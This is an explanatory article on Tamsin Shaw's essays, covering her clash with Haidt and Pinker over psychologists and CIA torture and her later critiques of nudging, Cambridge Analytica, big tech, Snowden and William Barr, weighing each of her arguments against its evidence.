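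Haidt and Pinker identified one clear case of selective quotation by Shaw. She had said that Pinker used "rationality" to mean the interchangeability of perspectives and mutually beneficial exchange, "rather than any higher-order philosophical theory". In his next sentence, Pinker connects the idea with the Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and the social contract. But Haidt and Pinker also misquoted Shaw. They said she had called psychological and biological facts "morally irrelevant", a phrase she had used to describe Greene's view of personal factors, such as whether a harm happens close up. Her claim that neuroscience "can tell us nothing" was also narrower than they suggested, because it concerned whether the outcome of a piece of reasoning is justified.

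In the rest of the letter, Haidt and Pinker accused Shaw of arguing through guilt by association. She had written that it was "easy to imagine" these psychologists dismissing revulsion at torture as an unreliable gut response. Haidt and Pinker asked the seven psychologists she mentioned whether they would, and all seven said no. Shaw had offered no evidence to the contrary, though people accused of something will naturally deny it. She had also criticized Haidt for tweeting a link to an article that said the Senate report would change few minds about torture. The letter pointed out that he had retweeted a comparison between asking whether torture works and asking whether slavery is commercially feasible.

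In her reply, Shaw denied that she meant to blame anyone for torture because of their links with Seligman. She said she wanted to ask whether positive psychology encourages the "rigorous moral self-reflection" that the profession now needed. She said the links she had drawn reflected deep intellectual debts to the movement, not personal ties. Haidt, for example, had co-edited a 2003 book on positive psychology with a foreword by Seligman. She also defended her appeal to imagination, which she saw as the way people take responsibility for how others will use their work.

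This position is more reasonable than the one in the essay, where the link between cooperation and torture looks like an accusation. But if the question was whether these authors reflect seriously on morality, their writing about torture would have been better evidence than who taught in whose program.

### What Seligman knew

The magazine published a letter from Seligman two weeks later. He called the essay defamatory and said he had spent his life trying to cure learned helplessness. By his account, Mitchell and Hubbard sat silently through the December meeting, and all his later conversations with them were about helping captured Americans. He said he did not hear that the CIA might be using torture until years later, from an article by Jane Mayer in the *New Yorker*.

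Shaw found this last claim extraordinary and listed what the press had published before Mayer's article of July 2005. On April 26, 2002, the *New York Times* reported that psychologists were helping with the coercive interrogation of Abu Zubaydah. That December, the *Washington Post* described sleep deprivation and painful positions. The photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared in April 2004, and in June the *Post* reported on a leaked Justice Department memo that discussed how much psychological harm amounts to torture.

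The list makes it hard to believe that Seligman, an eminent psychologist with CIA contacts, noticed nothing until 2005. It is much weaker evidence of what he knew when he helped them, because only the first of these stories had appeared by the time he gave his lecture on May 17, 2002. Shaw acknowledges in this reply that Hoffman's team lacked the information to say what Seligman knew or thought.

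She also argued that he should have asked why the CIA, rather than the military, was inviting him to speak about captured soldiers. But Seligman (2018) wrote in *Health Psychology Open* that Jessen had invited him in February 2002 on behalf of the military agency that ran SERE, in a letter Jessen signed as a senior Defense Department psychologist. If so, the invitation would have looked less odd than Shaw suggests. Hoffman's team, however, said that Hubbard and Mitchell, both of the CIA, asked him to speak. Both accounts could be true, since Seligman's CIA visitors also proposed the topic.

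Seligman's memory is a weak point. He accepts that the April 2002 meeting with Hubbard, Mitchell and Jessen took place but says he cannot recall it. Yet he is certain that nobody there mentioned detainees, because he would have remembered if they had. Hubbard supports him and adds that neither he nor Mitchell ever discussed interrogation with Seligman. But if the two men were hiding a secret program from Seligman, their word is decent evidence only of what they told him, not of what he guessed.

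The Hoffman report became controversial. Marks (2018), the editor who had asked Seligman for his account, called it "full of speculation, unsubstantiated evidence, and innuendo". The investigators were more cautious than that about Seligman, at least. They said they had stopped looking into his case because they saw no connection with APA officials. So Haidt and Pinker were fair to say that Hoffman found no evidence that Seligman knew, but the lack of evidence does not clear him.

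### How the two arguments hold up

Peter Levine, who writes about civic life and moral philosophy, thought the essay "very important" but too compressed for readers new to the subject, so he restated its argument. In his version, psychologists want their work on morality to be free of values, which attracts them to neuroscience, evolutionary biology and game theory. He continues that people who think about morality only in this way have no moral compass of their own but learn techniques for manipulating others, so it is no surprise that some of them advised on torture. Levine concedes that this last step "may be a bit of an ad hominem" and defends the philosophical point without it.

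His defense is clearer than Shaw's. Researchers must decide which behavior counts as moral before they can study moral behavior. Greed may have evolved because it helped people gather resources, but a scientist who therefore called it a virtue would be making a moral mistake that no experiment could correct. Haidt can show that many people treat authority and sanctity as moral values, but whether they are right to do so is a separate question. Haidt and Pinker accept this distinction in principle, but Haidt's advice to liberals seems to need a premise about the value of cooperation that his data cannot establish.

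Shaw goes too far in the other direction when she says that nobody has shown how psychology and neuroscience could add any insight into which gut feelings to trust. Suppose a judge learns from a study of her sentencing that she punishes defendants with a certain accent more harshly. She can conclude only by moral reasoning that accents should not matter, but she might never have discovered her bias that way. Haidt and Pinker defend roughly this role for psychology, and it survives Berker's objection because the moral premise is explicit. Shaw is right, though, that people turned against slavery and racial prejudice without the help of brain scans.

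In a March 2016 blog post, *Moral philosophy and empirical psychology*, Leiter sided narrowly with the psychologists. He repeated his admiration for Shaw's work on Nietzsche but called her essay "unfair and misleading" and "a kind of slippery guilt by association". He also criticized the psychologists' philosophy, calling Greene's work "spectacularly and notoriously confused" and saying that Haidt and Pinker fall short in interpreting what their own results mean for philosophy.

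He was right about the association. The CIA program was winding down by the end of 2004, while Pinker's book came out in 2011 and Haidt's in 2012, so neither book can have influenced it. Shaw does not show that Mitchell or Jessen held any theory of cooperation. Both had experience of simulated torture from SERE, and money and fear of another attack explain a good deal without reference to moral psychology.

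Her complaint about conflicts of interest is much stronger, because it rests on what the APA did. A professional body that depends on military money and goodwill is badly placed to tell the military what psychologists must refuse to do. *Nadine Weidman on the Hoffman Report* (History of the Human Sciences, 2023) summarizes research by Joy Rohde, who argues that psychology and the national security services were entangled long before the War on Terror and that both benefited.

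### Why psychology?

Shaw does not seem to have explained in any interview why she took up this subject. The best evidence of her reasons is her reply to Haidt and Pinker, where she says that moral psychology had become prominent "at the same time as an extraordinary moral crisis" in the profession, and that this coincidence called for scrutiny. The Hoffman report came out seven months before her essay, which is consistent with this explanation. It is unclear whether she or an editor chose the nine works.

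In the same reply she says that moral psychology has long been valued by philosophers, "perhaps by none so much as Friedrich Nietzsche", the main subject of her scholarship. She does not mention her 2007 book. Its claim that the public cannot recognize moral experts may have led her to question psychologists' moral authority, but this is an inference. It is also an inference that her earlier reviews, which discussed religious "tricks" and imitation geniuses, are connected to her suspicion of the "aura of authority" that she thought psychologists had gained from neuroscience.

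At the end of the year she wrote about theater again, reviewing Sam Gold's production of *Othello*. In *The Iago Problem*, Shaw (2016) observed that people now tend to explain sustained cruelty as sociopathy, the result of an injury, or a warped idea of the good. Cooperman (2021), in *What If Iago Secretly Loved Othello?*, quotes her as saying that Daniel Craig's Iago instead chooses freedom, conquest and "the laughter permitted by moral indifference".

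## Essays on behavioral technology, data companies and the state, 2017 onward

Four months after the Iago piece, Shaw returned to psychology. *The Invisible Manipulators of Your Mind*, in the *New York Review of Books* of April 20, 2017, reviews *The Undoing Project*, Michael Lewis's book about the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their research underlies much of *behavioral science*, the study of how people judge and act, often with the aim of changing what they do. Lewis tells a happy story in which people learn about their mistakes and correct them. Shaw thinks he ignores those who want to exploit the mistakes instead.

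Many economists had assumed that people facing uncertainty weigh each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option that is best on average. Kahneman and Tversky found that people depart from this in regular ways. In their *prospect theory*, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, so someone may refuse a coin toss that would win them $110 or cost them $100. People also judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, which is why many Americans feared terrorism more than car crashes after September 11. Because these errors are predictable, they are useful to anyone who wants to influence a decision.

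A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making it much more expensive. People tend to leave things as they are, so an employer can raise saving by enrolling all employees in a retirement plan and letting them opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw regulation in the Obama White House, call this approach "libertarian paternalism" because it leaves people free to choose while aiming to make them "better off, as judged by themselves".

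Shaw doubts that the right to opt out means much when people don't know that someone is influencing them. Kahneman taught classes in 2007 and 2008 to an audience that included the founders of Amazon and Google. He told them about *priming*, which uses cues that people do not consciously notice and so cannot decline, such as smiling faces flashed on a screen too quickly to see. Shaw also quotes Frank Babetski, a CIA analyst who calls Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* a "must read" for intelligence officers and says that deceptions depend on the target's unchallenged biases.

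Shaw objects more deeply to the phrase "as judged by themselves". Kahneman argued that people are poor judges of their own well-being, and he helped found a field that tries to measure it more objectively. If psychologists also influence what people want out of life, a person's later satisfaction is weak evidence that they chose freely.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the essay, but defenders of nudging had already answered similar complaints. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, and Abstraction*, argued that people keep their agency because they keep their freedom of choice, and that they always choose within some arrangement of options. A cafeteria, for example, has to put something at eye level. The behavioral scientist Eldar Shafir (2015) concluded more bluntly that people should be "more willing to manipulate for the good". The economist Robert Sugden, by contrast,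 criticizes Thaler and Sunstein for switching between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves", and says their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either.

Sunstein's defense works well for the retirement plan. An employer can explain the default to everyone, and it will probably still work, whereas a flashed face works only if nobody notices it. Shaw tends not to distinguish between the two. She also misreads one of her examples. Jeff Bezos told Amazon's shareholders that its Selling Coach program produced more than 70 million automated nudges in a typical week, and Shaw doubts that these leave Amazon's customers fully free. But the program nudges the merchants who sell on the site. Sunstein has since written a book against manipulation, which he summarizes in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, so he and Shaw may disagree mainly about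 which practices count as manipulation.

### Doubts about the science

Like Greene, Kahneman divides thought into a fast process, which he calls System One, and a slow one that can correct it, which he calls System Two. Shaw, following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, objects that slow reasoning also depends on intuition. Nobody can prove the law of noncontradiction without already relying on it, so people accept it because it seems self-evident.

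This shows less than Shaw thinks, because the two sides mean different things by "intuition". Kahneman means a snap judgment, while Cohen means a judgment for which we can give no further reasons. A person can rely on logic they cannot prove and still catch a bad first guess by working through the sum. Shaw has a better point about how researchers identify errors. Before they say someone has misjudged a probability, they need to know that the person uses "probable" as a mathematician does, and that the answer doesn't come from a belief in luck or fate.

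She also cites the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack and his collaborators, who graded the studies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* on how likely they were to replicate. The chapter on priming got an F, but Kahneman and Tversky's own work got good grades, so the results cast far more doubt on priming than on the research on losses. *The rhetoric of reaction extended*, a response to Sunstein by critics of nudging, says that nudges often fail and that their effects are typically modest at best.

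Shaw argues that the techniques are worrying even if the science behind them is this shaky, because governments, religions and artists have used many of them for centuries without any theory, and companies can now test them and combine them with detailed data. The two-systems theory also makes the techniques look respectable, as if experts were supplying the rationality that ordinary people lack. She would prefer an education that trains everyone's critical faculties, though she fears that the pressure to exploit irrationality is already too great.

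### Cambridge Analytica and dual-use research

The 2017 essay also discusses Cambridge Analytica, a data company that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it had personality profiles of every American adult, based on four to five thousand pieces of data about each potential voter. Shaw warned that this was a sales pitch and that nobody could test such claims, because an election has no control group. In a footnote she cited Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist then using the surname Spectre, who had worked with SCL Group, Cambridge Analytica's British parent. He said the profiles were too inaccurate to be useful for individuals, though reliable when averaged over a place like California.

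To explain his methods, Nix described a man who wants to keep strangers off his private beach. A sign saying the beach is private might do little, but a sign warning of sharks would keep people out of the water. Shaw treats this as an appeal to unconscious fear. But a swimmer who believes the sign is rational to stay out. The sign works by deceiving people, and they can object to that whatever they think of Kahneman's two systems.

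In March 2018, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr published the account of a former employee, Christopher Wylie. Kogan had built an app that invited Facebook users to take a personality test, supposedly for academic research. According to Wylie, the app also collected data on all their friends without their consent, and SCL used the results in its election work. Shaw responded in the *New York Review of Books* with *The New Military-Industrial Complex of Big Data Psy-Ops*. She asked how such a company had come to draw on psychologists who studied happiness, kindness and love.

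Her explanation is *dual-use research*, which has both civilian and military or intelligence applications. During the Cold War, she says, the military and the CIA funded much of the classic work on personality, conformity and obedience, because controlling belief was a matter of national security. That January, in *The Bitter Secret of 'Wormwood'*, she had written about an extreme case, the CIA program MK-ULTRA, in which agents tried to control people's minds with LSD, hypnosis and electric shocks.

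In Shaw's account, the war on terror revived this alliance. Martin Seligman, whose research on learned helplessness figured in the 2016 dispute, said in 2003 that the war with jihadis should take precedence over other academic work. Penn's World Well-Being Project, which grew out of his interest in using the internet to study personality, worked with the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Kosinski and a colleague had devised an app that inferred personality from Facebook "likes". Several of Kosinski's papers list DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a funder. Kosinski says that Kogan more or less reverse-engineered the app for SCL.

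These links show that the same methods could serve both well-being research and political campaigns, but not that the security agencies steered the research toward elections. Shaw says the outcome was "by no means inevitable" and concedes that the Templeton Foundation, a private charity, funded nearly all of Seligman's projects, which may have been entirely civilian. Her chronology is also somewhat forced. She dates the war on terror from a directive that President Clinton issued in 1998, the year Seligman founded positive psychology, but most people date it from September 2001, which removes the coincidence.

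The essay's main claim is philosophical. Shaw accepts that military research on viruses and tumors has led to great medical advances. But she thinks psychology is different, because a science that aims to produce tools for changing behavior is "bound to" see people as "manipulable subjects rather than rational agents". Citizens of a democracy are supposed to judge reasons for themselves, so a government that adopts this view of them undermines its own principles.

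"Bound to" is too strong, because Shaw's own 2017 essay cites work by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues on teaching people to overcome their biases, which uses the same kind of research to make them *more* rational. The claim is more convincing if it is about money, since a client who pays to win votes has little reason to pay for better-informed voters.

Some of Shaw's remedies are more practical than others. She wants closer attention to private companies that do both military and civilian work, and she wants academics to stop applying the perspective of propaganda research to social problems. Politicians should inform voters about their policies instead of finding better ways to get their personal information. Social media companies should protect data much better, and the public might eventually tolerate fewer platforms that make their money by selling it. Data protection is the easiest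 of these to write into law. It also makes sense even if the data doesn't help anyone sway voters, because taking it without people's consent still wrongs them.

### Public money and the Big Five

In *Beware the Big Five*, Shaw (2018) turned to the much larger companies whose platforms carry such campaigns. The Big Five are Microsoft, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Google, not the five personality traits that also feature in the Cambridge Analytica story. The essay reviews *The Darkening Web*, Alexander Klimburg's book on conflict in cyberspace. Klimburg regards these companies as independent, with purely commercial interests, but Shaw thinks the government helped to make them what they are and then gave up control.

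She draws much of her evidence from Linda Weiss's *America Inc.?* and Mariana Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State*. DARPA paid for early work on the internet and on much of the technology in a smartphone. A federal program for small businesses was investing $2.5 billion a year when Weiss wrote, and took no shares in return. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund, was at first the only investor in the data company Palantir, and it sponsored the startup whose product became Google Earth. Companies usually keep the patents and can sell the technology to anyone. Taxpayers therefore bear much of the risk, while the companies keep most of the profit. Apple held much of its profit in Irish subsidiaries to avoid tax.

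According to Shaw, the government also supported these near-monopolies because they gave America influence abroad. She cites a 2007 book in which Martin Libicki, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, proposed a "friendly conquest" of other countries through their dependence on American technology. Meanwhile, the founders of Facebook and Google kept more than half the votes in their companies. Shaw concludes that public confidence in information now depends on the goodwill of a few billionaires. In effect, her older worry about the state's ideological power now extends to companies.

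Shaw's financial argument is convincing, but she connects it only loosely to persuasion. The companies' advertising systems might change votes in a way that touch screens and satellite maps do not, but she does not show that public money built those systems. She points instead to contractors such as SCL and Palantir, which the government paid to analyze data and which could then use similar methods for private clients. That concern is reasonable, though it explains little about how Facebook became powerful. She also cites a study by IBM and Oxford Economics, which found that older corporations owned about 80 percent of the relevant data, and replies that Silicon Valley is much better at exploiting its share.

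### Do the tools work?

Shaw calls the Big Five's tools of persuasion the most sophisticated that humans have ever devised. Most of her evidence is about who saw what. In her *New York Review of Books* essay, she cites Facebook's estimates that 11.4 million Americans saw advertisements bought by Russians and that free posts from Russian-backed groups reached 126 million people. Those figures don't measure how many people read the material to the end or changed their minds.

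The evidence on Cambridge Analytica supports her caution in 2017 more than her alarm in 2018. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported in October 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. It thought the company had probably exaggerated how much data it held on Americans, and it found that some staff doubted the accuracy of their own predictions. These findings make it unlikely that the company had a secret weapon, but they don't show how many votes the campaign moved or excuse the way Kogan's app gathered its data.

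Shaw's warning about the Big Five could still be right. If a company controlled a system that could persuade people better than professionals can, it would have real political power, even if the system relied on open argument. But she does not show that any of the five companies had such a system.

### Snowden and the rule of law

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013. Although Shaw is a critic of data companies and intelligence agencies, *Edward Snowden Reconsidered* (Shaw, 2018) argues that the story Snowden and his allies told about the leaks encouraged contempt for liberal democracy and served Vladimir Putin. She says there is no evidence that Snowden was a Russian or Chinese agent, and that nobody can know his motives.

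Her best example is PRISM, an NSA program for obtaining messages from internet companies. Early reports said the agency had "direct access" to the servers of nine companies, but Shaw says the program operated under existing surveillance law, and the companies cooperated once the NSA had targeted a particular suspect. Newspapers published corrections, but many people went on believing in a lawless "deep state", and Snowden never used his fame to correct them. Putin used this to call the internet a CIA plot and to defend each government's control over its own part of it.

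Shaw divides critics of official hypocrisy into those who expose it because they want the state to obey its own laws and those who, like the Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt, think law is only ever a disguise for power. She places Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, close to Schmitt. She thinks Snowden's other allies came to a similar cynicism through anger at American conduct in Iraq and Guantánamo. Snowden himself told an audience in 2016 that politics was among the "least reliable means of achieving effective change".

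But the democratic accountability Shaw recommends depended on Snowden's leak, because voters and most legislators cannot hold officials responsible for a program they have never heard of. She acknowledges that President Obama credited Snowden with starting a necessary public debate, and she counts whistleblowing among the legitimate checks on government. The suspicion of lawlessness also had some basis, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the bulk collection of telephone records, which Snowden had exposed, went beyond what Congress had authorized. Shaw could reply that the ruling shows the courts working and so counts against Snowden's despair of politics, although the courts first needed the information he leaked.

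Much of the essay concerns Snowden's friends and their friends, and in this it resembles the weakest part of her case against the psychologists. The *New York Review of Books* added two corrections at the end. An earlier version had misstated the number of documents Snowden released and had wrongly said that the search engine DuckDuckGo let its partners collect user data.

### Oligarchs and William Barr

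Shaw's essays of 2019 were more directly about power and money. *The Oligarch Threat* (Shaw, 2019) began with July 24 of that year, when Boris Johnson became British prime minister and Robert Mueller testified to Congress about Russian interference in the 2016 election. *Putin, Bannon & Silicon Valley* (Shaw, 2019), published in November by the British news site Byline Times, described a Russian system in which the state protects favored businesses and their owners invest where the Kremlin wants. She thought Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others on the American right admired this arrangement.

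Shaw wrote that America did not yet have such loyal oligarchs, but that the heads of the Big Five had grown rich with public help and had a lot to lose. Mark Zuckerberg had called Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up the big technology companies an "existential threat" to Facebook. He met Trump privately in September 2019, and a few days later announced that Facebook would not ban lies in political ads. Shaw presents this as an early sign of what the companies might do to keep their power. She has no evidence of a bargain, though the timing is suggestive.

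The essay also contains one of her few remarks on artificial intelligence. She complained that Google's AI laboratory in Beijing was creating products that China's military could use, and gave the software TensorFlow as an example. But Google released TensorFlow in 2015, two years before it announced the laboratory. Shaw does not appear to have written or spoken publicly about AI safety.

Shaw returned to Schmitt in January 2020 with *William Barr* (Shaw, 2020), an essay on Trump's attorney general. In it she recalls arguing about Schmitt as a graduate student in England in the late 1990s and while teaching at Princeton in the early 2000s. Schmitt held that law rests on a sovereign who decides, above all, who is a friend and who is an enemy. Barr had told the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, that foreign relations and war demand "speed, secrecy, unity of purpose, and prudent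 judgment", and that the Constitution generally leaves them to the president. Shaw found echoes of Schmitt in this speech and in Barr's warning that communities that did not respect the police might lose their protection.

The historian Martin Jay, in *Bill Barr and the "Unitary Executive Theory"*, called the essay "widely discussed" and the comparison provocative. The comparison fits the remark about the police better than the speech. Barr claimed to be reporting what the Constitution's framers intended, which historians and judges can check, whereas Schmitt thought that in an emergency the sovereign's decision came before any constitution. Shaw could answer that a president would have much the same power under either theory, since she describes Barr's view as giving the president "unlimited scope" in matters of national security.

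The Barr essay appears to be her most recent, and the biography on Shaw's website lists no book after *Nietzsche's Political Skepticism*.
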